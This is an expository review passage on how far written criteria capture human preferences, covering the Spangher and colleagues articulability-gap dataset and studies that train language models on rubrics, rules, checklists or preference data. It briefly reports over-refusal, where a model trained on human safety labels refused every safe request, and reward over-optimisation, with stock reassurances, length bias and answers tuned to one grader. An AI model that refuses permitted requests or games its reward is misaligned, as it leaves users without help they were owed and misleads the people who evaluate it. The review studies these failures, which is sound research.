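Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They recorded 317 million judgements that people had already made for their own purposes, rather than asking raters for opinions. Some came from gatekeepers, who accept or reject each text, as a conference does with papers. Others came from curators, who pick a few winners from a large pool, or from communities, whose members vote, follow or cite. The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, and 28 of them have the results needed to measure what written criteria miss.

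The simplest of the three predictors uses executable checks, such as a program that tests whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The second adds written criteria. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scores each text on criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and another model learns how to combine the scores. The third predictor, the full model, is a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that Spangher and colleagues trained on the texts and the choices. They trained it both with and without the criterion scores and used the better result, which slightly favours the full model. The full model can use patterns that nobody has named. The articulability gap is how much better it predicts the choices than the checks and criteria do.

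Each predictor's accuracy is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly picked text that people chose than to a randomly picked text that they didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the chosen texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and the others score 0.6 and 0.2, the predictor is right in three of the four pairs, so its AUC is 0.75.

One task is to predict which stories got more upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a shared prompt. Checks alone had an AUC of 0.609, checks and criteria 0.665, and the full model 0.792.

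### Searching for criteria

In the main search, Spangher and colleagues gave a language model texts with their outcomes and had it propose criteria that might predict the outcomes. They then showed it the texts whose outcomes its criteria had predicted wrongly and had it propose more. They also drew on 53,413 human-written criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They refined the instructions for each criterion without looking at people's choices. For example, they checked whether the judge gave the same scores on repeated runs.

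Adding criteria soon stopped helping much. On story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at about 0.668.

To estimate the value of criteria that the search had missed, Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. If most of the latest catch belongs to known species, few are probably left to find. Here each criterion is a species, and the estimated limit on the missing value is

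$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu},$$

where $G$ is the AUC gained during the search and $\mu$ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009. Undiscovered criteria should then raise the AUC to 0.674 at most.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by stopping searches early and comparing the limit with what later rounds gained. According to a footnote, the limit held in all 30 tests, but in the detailed results it held in 18, with two borderline cases. Most failures came in the first rounds, and from the third round on the limit held in 13 of 16 tests.

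Adding criteria from other search methods, a tougher test, raised the AUC on story upvotes from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain that the limit allowed. Gains exceeded the limit, by varying amounts, on ten of 13 tasks. The limit seems to reflect what more of the same search would find, which is less than a different search could find. When Spangher and colleagues pooled all the criteria and added the allowance for undiscovered ones, the average share of predictable preference that criteria missed fell from 38% to 21%.

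### Removing misleading features

The full model could also score higher for reasons unrelated to quality. A press release may name a company that newspapers always cover, and a story may contain clues to when its author posted it. To find such features, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of each text and scored it again. If a criterion about pacing still separates popular stories from unpopular ones after scrambling, it must be measuring something like length or vocabulary. They also checked whether a criterion still predicted anything among texts that shared a suspect feature, such as year or topic, and used a language model to classify each feature as concerning the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

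To test the procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but was worded as if it were about comic technique. The criterion predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.70. When they compared only jokes with the mark to each other, or only jokes without it, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, and the procedure correctly flagged the criterion.

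After identifying misleading features, the researchers deleted them from the texts where possible, as with signatures and automatic notices. When a feature was very common, they compared only texts that shared it. For the rest, they calculated how much of a model's score the features could predict and subtracted that part. Subtraction can also remove part of the score that reflects real quality, for instance if longer stories tend to be better because more happens in them.

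### The articulated share

Spangher and colleagues express the result as the share of the full model's improvement over guessing that checks and criteria reproduce:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5} .$$

For story upvotes this is 0.165/0.292, or 57%, and that is the figure they report. It uses the full model's AUC before they subtracted the effects of 70 misleading features, which lowered it to 0.737. It also leaves out the criteria from other search methods. Changing either input makes a large difference:

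| | Full model before subtraction (0.792) | Full model after subtraction (0.737) |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria from the main search (0.665)** | 57% | 70% |
| **Criteria from all methods (0.703)** | 70% | 86% |

The right-hand column is probably too high, because it compares a corrected full model with uncorrected criteria. By the same comparison, the full model beat the main search's criteria on only three of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative, since the subtraction also removes real quality. They put more weight on the gain from adding the full model's score to a predictor that already has the criteria and the misleading features. For story upvotes, adding the score raised the AUC by 0.099, so the full model had found something that neither list contained. For predicting which answers won a bounty (a reward offered by the person who wanted the question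 answered), the gain was only 0.013 on a mathematics site and 0.006 on a programming site.

The share is also measured against one trained model, not against everything that people's choices depend on. At the machine learning conference ICLR, the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicts acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, well above the full model's 0.777. Reviewers influence the decision as well as predict it, but a better model might still predict acceptance more accurately from the papers. That would lower the articulated share unless the criteria also improved.

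### Differences between fields and judges

By Spangher and colleagues' main calculation, written criteria capture at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, taking each field as a whole. Fiction and academic research have the largest gaps. Individual tasks vary a good deal:

| Choice to predict | Who chose | Checks | Checks and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
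|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | Community | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a paper | Community | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Paper picked for a conference highlight | Curators | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Votes for a mathematics answer | Community | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Joke upvotes | Community | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Agency responded to a public comment | Gatekeeper | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
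| News outlets used a press release | Gatekeepers | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| Bounty for a programming answer | Curator | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |

Even in mathematics, programs that looked for correct formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, with AUCs of at most 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Criteria about unjustified steps and clear argument reached 0.65 or 0.66.

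Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only about 30% of predictable preference for humour, but adding criteria raised this to 85%. The most useful criteria for jokes included misdirection followed by a reveal, and "virality/shareability". Judging whether people would share a joke is close to judging directly whether it is good, so the second criterion hardly explains what makes a joke good. An articulated share of 85% therefore means that a language model can make good predictions from criteria like these, but it doesn't show that someone without a sense of humour could apply them.

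Curators' preferences were the easiest to capture in criteria, and communities' preferences were the hardest. Curators may have to defend their selections, which would favour reasons they can state. Gaps also tended to grow with the number of people behind a choice, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. However, tasks with many judges are mostly community votes, so the correlation could reflect something else about voting, such as the advantage of being seen early.

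Some of what seems impossible to put into words is disagreement between communities. One task combined moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit forums about books, television and horror stories. A single model using checks and criteria had an AUC of 0.606, while the full model had 0.889. When Spangher and colleagues fitted the same criteria separately to each forum, the AUC ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. Each forum's standards were fairly easy to state, but no single set of weights suited them all. On eight other tasks, fitting subfields separately didn't help.

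### Choosing one item from a group

An employer who uses a model to pick the best of several drafts cares about the draft it picks, not the model's AUC. Spangher and colleagues therefore had each model pick one item from groups, such as the answers to one question, that contained both items people had chosen and items they hadn't. Selection regret is how much more often the full model picked an item people had chosen than the criteria-based model did. A regret of 0.171 means the full model did so in about 17 more of every 100 groups.

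| Task | Selection regret | 95% confidence interval | When picks differed, full model right : criteria right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 0.171 | 0.125 to 0.216 | 4.4 : 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 0.109 | 0.078 to 0.140 | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.067 | 0.029 to 0.103 | 1.4 : 1 |
| Papers picked for a highlight | 0.065 | 0.020 to 0.109 | 1.3 : 1 |
| Story upvotes | 0.061 | 0.013 to 0.107 | 1.5 : 1 |

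For citations, these figures imply that only the full model was right in about 22 of 100 groups, and only the criteria were right in about 5. For story upvotes, the numbers are about 18 and 12, so the criteria identified many popular stories that the full model missed. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks. If neither model had an advantage, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

A small gap in AUC doesn't guarantee good picks. On the mathematics site, accepted answers had a smaller gap than answer votes but a much larger regret (about 0.067 against 0.014). When the leading candidates are close in quality, slightly worse scoring can change which one is picked.

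These results show that the full model better predicts what people chose, but they don't show that its picks are better work. If people cited papers because their topics were fashionable, a model that detects fashionable topics will have lower regret than one that scores the papers' reasoning.

Spangher and colleagues also tested whether selecting by criteria pushes generated text away from preferences that the criteria leave out. They had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added human responses, and ranked them all with both the full model and the criteria. On average, the full model's top response was at the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top response was only at the 60th percentile of the full model's. In one set of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a dramatic scene between master and apprentice, half of it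 dialogue, and the full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue.

No person judged these stories, so either model's favourite could be the worse story. The asymmetry may also come partly from the design, because the full model could take account of most of what the criteria measured, but the criteria left out what only the full model had learned. The researchers also didn't train a language model on either ranking, so the test shows that the two rankings would reward different stories, but not what a language model would write after training on either one.

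### What the gap may contain

Timing is a serious problem for the result on story upvotes. A predictor that used only a story's posting time and position in the thread had an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's. Adding timing to the list of misleading features reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. Comparing only stories with similar positions in the thread reduced it by about 30%. Spangher and colleagues had decided beforehand to reject the gap if timing accounted for more than half of it. The first reduction is more than half and the second is less, so they call the result mixed.

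Citations partly measure a topic's popularity. When Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria model data on how often similarly worded papers had been cited, without adding any criteria, the gap shrank by 46%. A researcher who follows the field would know which topics are attracting attention, so this could count as unstated expertise, but it is different from seeing that a particular paper is well argued.

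The gap also depends on which judge applies the criteria. On joke upvotes, replacing Gemma-4-31B with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge lowered the AUC of checks and criteria from 0.752 to 0.679, a drop larger than the gap reported for that task. Every alternative judge did worse than Gemma, so a weak judge makes preferences look harder to put into words than they are. Spangher and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would raise the AUC by at most 0.031. But they extrapolated from judges no stronger than Gemma, and no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

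In a test closer to direct judgement, the researchers asked Gemma one yes-or-no question about the outcome, without criteria. Its answers predicted citations with an AUC of 0.835, far better than the criteria it had applied one by one. On stories, its direct answers did worse than the criteria (0.607 against 0.669). For citations, dividing the judgement into criteria seems to have lost information Gemma already had. However, Gemma may have recognised famous papers from its training data, and the researchers couldn't rule this out.

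Another experiment suggests that the features of a story are easier to put into words than the standard for judging it. Gemma described each story in 60 words without being shown its vote count. Spangher and colleagues trained a model on these descriptions and the votes. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of complete stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria. They mostly covered plot and tone, for example that the plot took a comic turn, and removing all praise and criticism from them made almost no difference. So words can convey most of what the full-story model uses in a particular story, but a model still had to learn from tens of thousands of votes which combinations of features readers like. This resembles Sibley's point about the delicate vase.

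Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. They ruled out some other explanations for the gap, but if asked, people might still be able to state a preference that a set of criteria misses.

### Recovering principles from preferences

Other researchers start from people's choices and try to work out principles that would reproduce them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) begins with pairs of outputs in which someone has marked a preference. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices, and the method groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each principle predicts the choices and discards the weak ones. The remaining list, called a constitution, goes to a language model that judges the pairs again. The aim is to find a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that maximises

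$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{pairs where the model using } c \text{ makes the original choice}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

The limit on length keeps the list readable. The principles can also reveal a bias, for instance if following "prefer the longer answer" reproduces many of the choices people made, though the principles may not be their actual reasons.

Agreement alone doesn't show how much of the preference the principles have captured. Suppose a constitution reproduces 70 of 100 choices by the clinic's evaluators. If a model trained on thousands of their choices could predict only 72, the principles have captured 20/22, or 91%, of the improvement over guessing. If it could predict 90, they have captured only half. The full model gives Spangher and colleagues this missing comparison, and they used it to test three published ways of discovering criteria. HypoGeniC keeps a list of up to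 20 hypotheses and replaces some when mistakes accumulate. ExperiGen proposes about 120 and tests them on labelled examples. HypotheSAEs uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a representation of a text into many numerical features, only a few of which are active at once. It selects the 20 features that best separate chosen texts from the others, and a language model names each one from the texts that activate it most. The table gives the articulated share for each method before any correction of the full model:

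| Source of criteria | Story upvotes | Joke upvotes | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs (better of two versions) | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| HypoGeniC | 40% | 75% | 26% |
| ExperiGen | 65% | 77% | 59% |
| Spangher and colleagues' own search | 57% | 77% | 40% |
| All of them together | 70% | 87% | 59% |

ExperiGen's longer lists make this comparison uneven, but more criteria don't always help much. On joke upvotes, eight criteria from a rubric generator designed for training language models did nearly as well as the 74 from the main search, with an AUC of 0.678 against 0.689.

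Developers can also put a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model to inspect what the model responds to. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes each feature based on the texts that activate it, and the researchers sort the features by whether they are associated with responses people prefer or reject. One feature associated with preferred responses corresponds to structured, analytical content such as calculation or programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers on a truthfulness test. Four of its ten strongest features concern whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

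These labels help people understand a reward model, but they aren't a substitute for it, because the model calculates its reward from how strongly each feature responds, not from the few words that describe the feature. Someone given only the label "ethical considerations" might score the same answers quite differently from the model. To find out how much of human preference the labels capture, researchers have to give them to a separate judge as criteria, as Spangher and colleagues did with HypotheSAEs.

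They also tried to name what their full model had learned beyond the criteria. They examined its features with a sparse autoencoder, and asked two people to compare texts that the criteria had underrated with texts that they hadn't. The annotators mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty. None of these attempts narrowed the gap by more than 0.025. They also had a language model write new criteria after studying texts that the old ones had misjudged, but these improved the predictions no more than criteria it wrote after comparing two random sets of texts.

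## Training models on criteria or on preferences

Developers can train a language model on people's preferences without first putting those preferences into words. In the standard method, people choose between outputs, and the training algorithm uses their choices, whatever their reasons. Since 2022, developers have also trained models on written principles, rules, checklists and rubrics, either in place of human choices or alongside them. To find out which works better, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on criteria and another on human preferences, then ask people to judge both copies' outputs. Studies of rubrics often leave out at least one part of this test.

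### How each kind of training works

Suppose the clinic wants a model that writes its letters. To train it on preferences, the clinic first has the model imitate some good letters. The model then writes two letters for each of several thousand test results, evaluators choose the better letter in each pair, and the clinic fits a reward model to these choices. It does this by reducing the Bradley–Terry loss, which shrinks as the chosen letter's score rises relative to the rejected one's. If the reward model gives the chosen letter 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5, the loss is 0.97. If the clinic adjusts the reward model so that the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the loss falls to 0.31. The letter-writing model then writes new letters and learns from the reward model's scores. No evaluator reads these new letters, so the clinic relies on the reward model to score them as its evaluators would. Some developers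 skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the letter-writing model on the pairs themselves to make the chosen letter more likely relative to the rejected one.

To train the model on criteria, the clinic needs a rubric for each prompt, which an expert or another language model can write. The model writes several letters for the prompt, and an LLM judge scores each one on the rubric. In the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, group relative policy optimisation, each reward $r_i$ then becomes

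$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. If four letters earn 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The results are 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94, so training pushes the model towards the first two letters and away from the others.

If all four letters meet every criterion, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if an evaluator would easily pick a favourite. A reward model's scores hardly ever tie, so the algorithm has differences to learn from, though some of the small ones will be noise.

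### Principles that guide a model's choices

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a model using both human preferences and written principles. They wanted it to refuse harmful requests and explain its objections rather than reply evasively. They kept human choices as the training signal for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they replaced them with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They admit that they put the principles together in a fairly ad hoc way.

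In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote them. Bai and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the trained model wrote pairs of responses to harmful requests, and another model chose the better one in each pair, also using a randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as with human preferences.

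In this method, the model compared whole responses using the principle as guidance, without adding up scores. A principle about a wise and friendly person leaves almost everything to judgement. Changing the number of principles did not clearly affect how harmless the rewritten answers were. The model probably already had a broad idea of harm, and the principles mainly prompted it to apply that idea.

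Crowdworkers compared the trained models' responses, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They found the model trained on the principles more harmless than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the model trained on human labels was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. The people who labelled the earlier training data chose the more harmless response, which often favoured evasive ones. The people who judged the final models had instructions to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. With too much training, the model trained on the principles also began to add stock reassurances to its answers, an early case of over-optimisation.

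### Rules added to a preference score

A general principle is too vague for a company that has already decided exactly which requests its model should refuse and how. Human choices can also differ from what the company wants. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes people at OpenAI ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Correcting this kind of mistake in preference data often means collecting new labels, whereas a company using rules can edit a sentence.

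Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i ,$$

where $R_{\text{preference}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on human choices about helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly one of these probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. They chose the weights by taking pairs of responses whose order the policy settles, and minimising

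$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}).$$

Suppose the preference score is 2.0 for a refusal that lectures the user and 1.5 for a brief, polite one. If only the lecture counts as judgemental, its total is $2.0 + w$. The loss reaches zero when $w$ is −1.5 or lower, because the polite refusal then leads by at least one point. The rules therefore have to carry enough weight to reverse the preference score's ranking where it conflicts with the policy.

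Researchers on the team judged the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them. They used 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse:

| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices about helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| The same, with human labels for safety | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
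| The same as the first row, with rules for safety | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, $2ab/(a+b)$, so it is low if either figure is low. The rules came out ahead, but only 1.3 points above the model with no safety training of its own.

Human labels did badly here partly because the labelled examples for safe requests included too few low-ranked refusals, so the model hadn't learned that refusing these requests was bad. After the first training run it refused every safe request in the test, and Mu and colleagues had to repair the data. More careful labelling might have narrowed the gap further. The judges also knew the policy very well, so their verdicts measure how closely each model followed OpenAI's rules, not which responses users would like. That is a reasonable measure for behaviour a company has specified in advance.

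The preference score still seems to have been useful. When Mu and colleagues trained on the rules alone for safety-related requests, the model refused slightly more safe requests. Applying the rules also required a capable grader. The smallest model Mu and colleagues tried classified the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

OpenAI could write one set of rules for refusals because the same few faults recur, but a medical question needs its own criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write criteria from reference answers and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. When adding up the scores, the researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.

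One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A dangerous answer that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and recommends the full 780 without any warning would score (1.0 + 0.7)/5.3, or 0.32. A safe answer that says only "give about 150", and so avoids the pitfall, would score barely higher, at (1.0 + 0.9)/5.3, or 0.36.

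A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one rating could treat the dangerous dose as outweighing everything else. This method worked better in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on a medical test, and 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test, than models trained on ratings from an LLM judge that had no rubric.

The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, and a language model checks answers against them. The survey also warns against relying on averages, because leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

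In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on some of HealthBench's conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Four of the results separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer behind it:

| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives a rating without a rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Judge gives a rating guided by a rubric** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

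A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. Using both helped most. Part of the rubrics' advantage therefore comes from information about the right answer, which a judge could also use without criteria. A model trained on the physicians' own criteria scored 34.8%, about the same as one trained on criteria that a language model wrote with access to a good answer.

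These models were compared only with models trained on an LLM judge's ratings or, in one case, trained to imitate expert answers, and never with a model trained on human preferences. The results therefore support giving a judge written criteria, but they can't show that criteria are a better training signal than human preferences.

The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards in training and marked the answers in the main medical test, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that this particular model scores highly. The test also resembles the training, because both check answers against lists of things to include. An answer that covers every possible point could score well on both, while a worried patient might prefer a shorter one, so a higher score doesn't show that people like the answers better. The science test is some reassurance, because the correct answers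 to its multiple-choice questions don't depend on the judge, but it measures knowledge and reasoning, not how well an answer is written.

### How well models apply criteria

This kind of training works only if the judge applies the criteria correctly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on university students' answers to four chemistry questions. People had marked the answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human markers in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on marked answers reached 86.8%, so it learned something from examples of marking that Gemini did not get from the wording of the criteria.

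Criteria for open-ended work leave more room for disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply 931 criteria to reports by AI research tools. The two agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} .$$

Kappa was 0.53, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. They disagreed on about 28% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. They ranked the three research tools in the same order, although the difference between the top two was statistically significant in only one judge's verdicts.

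In another test, Gemini classified chatbot responses as too short, too long or about right. It identified 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. The responses and their labels were synthetic, so the figures may not hold for real conversations. Still, a judge that rarely detects excess length would do little to stop training from rewarding it, even if the rubric includes a criterion about conciseness.

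### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included reward models trained on preferences, which Gunjal and colleagues did not. The researchers took 130,000 real requests to chatbots and had a language model write a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions for each. The checklist for a translation asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was accurate and complete.

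The model under training wrote two responses to each request. An LLM judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where possible, a program also checked the item. The weighted total determined which response was chosen and which was rejected, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Criteria therefore replaced the people who normally label the pairs, but the final step was ordinary preference training.

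For comparison, the researchers labelled pairs with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same LLM judge giving a single score without a checklist. The table shows the results in per cent:

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
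| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| LLM judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| LLM judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure whether responses follow detailed instructions, and the checklists did best on all of them. Their margin over the better reward model was largest on FollowBench, at almost five points, but was only 0.6 points on InFoBench. On IFEval, where a program checks the responses, the checklists hardly changed the model's strict score (shown here), and they did best mostly because training with the other labels lowered it. They raised a more lenient score from 75.0 to 77.3.

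Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an LLM judge prefers the model's responses to those of OpenAI's older GPT-4. Skywork did slightly better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Correcting for length on AlpacaEval cut Skywork's lead from 8.6 points to 4.4, so longer responses account for part of the lead. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Checklists did better on tests of whether a response met stated requirements, and the best reward model did better on tests of a judge's overall preference. No people compared the final responses, so it is unclear which kind of improvement users would have noticed.

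The clearest evidence for the checklists is the difference between the last two rows, because the same judge scored the responses in both. Without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and an incoherent mixture of several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0 respectively. However, with checklists the researchers kept the pairs that differed most on at least one item, whereas for the reward models they kept those with the largest overall difference. Better selection may account for some of the gain.

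The study also shows that a scoring method that ranks responses well isn't always good for training models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method can identify the better of two responses, both reward models beat the checklists at reasoning (98% and 97% against 89%) and by a wide margin at safety. Yet training with the checklists produced a model that followed instructions better. Viswanathan and colleagues note that others have also found only a weak relation between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training.

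Checklists worked better when the language model writing them had seen some responses. In one version, the model wrote the checklist from the request alone. In the other, it first read responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The second version raised the FollowBench score from 72.8 to 75.3 and made no real difference on InFoBench. Shankar and colleagues similarly observed that people discovered some of their criteria only while marking outputs. Criteria written this way were more useful here, at least for tests of following instructions, although Szymanski and colleagues worried that they would fit the outputs at hand too closely.

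### Creative writing

A request for three bullet points states most of the criteria for judging the response, but a request for a moving story doesn't. *StoryAlign* (2026) points out that writing, unlike mathematics or code, has no standard solution for a program to check. If reward models trained on human choices have an advantage over written criteria anywhere, it should be in creative writing.

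*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' preferences. On 2,480 other pairs, the reward models picked the story that readers preferred 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose LLM judge tested, although newer LLMs might do better. People also compared new stories written by language models, and their preferences agreed with the reward models' rankings. These results concern ranking, and the checklist study is a reason not to assume that a better ranker would train a better writer.

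Reward models may also be using cues other than literary quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and about the same length, and trained annotators had chosen the better one. Reward models that only output a score did badly, with a reported drop of 42 percentage points in accuracy. The study concludes that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were 30% more accurate. In *LitBench* the two kinds did equally well, perhaps because both had trained on thousands of stories similar to those in the test.

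Written reasoning also addresses a complaint in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) that earlier reward models can't explain why one story is better than another. But a model's explanation may not describe what determined its verdict, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students couldn't say what had affected them. Rao and Callison-Burch regard such explanations as rationalisations after the fact.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used both kinds of signal to train models to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or a friend's new car. One signal came from a reward model fitted to 7,896 pairs that a group of LLM agents had labelled after debating each greeting's strengths and weaknesses. The other came from an LLM judge that followed written principles of good writing and marked each greeting 1 or 0. The researchers improved the judge's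 instructions by analysing its mistakes, so these criteria came partly from examples.

Trained evaluators then scored the results on five weighted criteria, including language, creativity and emotional effect. The table shows the share of greetings that passed:

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge with principles | 95.0% | 92.4% |
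| Imitating examples, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Imitating examples, then judge with principles | 93.0% | 90.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge with principles is the better signal, but the table supports this only weakly. The judge's best version leads the reward model by 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per model, so a lead of 0.4 points would be two greetings. The two models also had different starting points. When both signals were used after training on examples, the reward model did better on both kinds of occasion. However, the judge also worked without prior training on examples, while training with the reward model alone did not converge.

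LLM agents had labelled the pairs, so neither side of this comparison used human preferences directly. People evaluated the greetings, but they scored them against a rubric, so the study can't show which greeting a reader would have chosen. Motwani and colleagues' experiment with stories suggests that, for creative work, the choice between comparing and scoring may matter as much as the choice between written criteria and unexplained preferences.

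Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, reject rubrics for creative work. They argue that a character's psychology affects the plot, which affects the tone and then the theme, and that a weighted sum leaves out these interactions. This objection holds for a fixed sum, as Sibley's example of regular metre showed, but not for a judge that reads all the criteria and gives one rating. Zou and Xu instead interviewed experts about particular creative decisions and trained a small model on about 100 of the resulting explanations. After training, the model was more sensitive to literary context on 20 test items (p = 0.041), with no significant change on factual ones. They measured this from the probabilities the model assigned to words. No person judged its writing, so it is unknown whether the writing improved.

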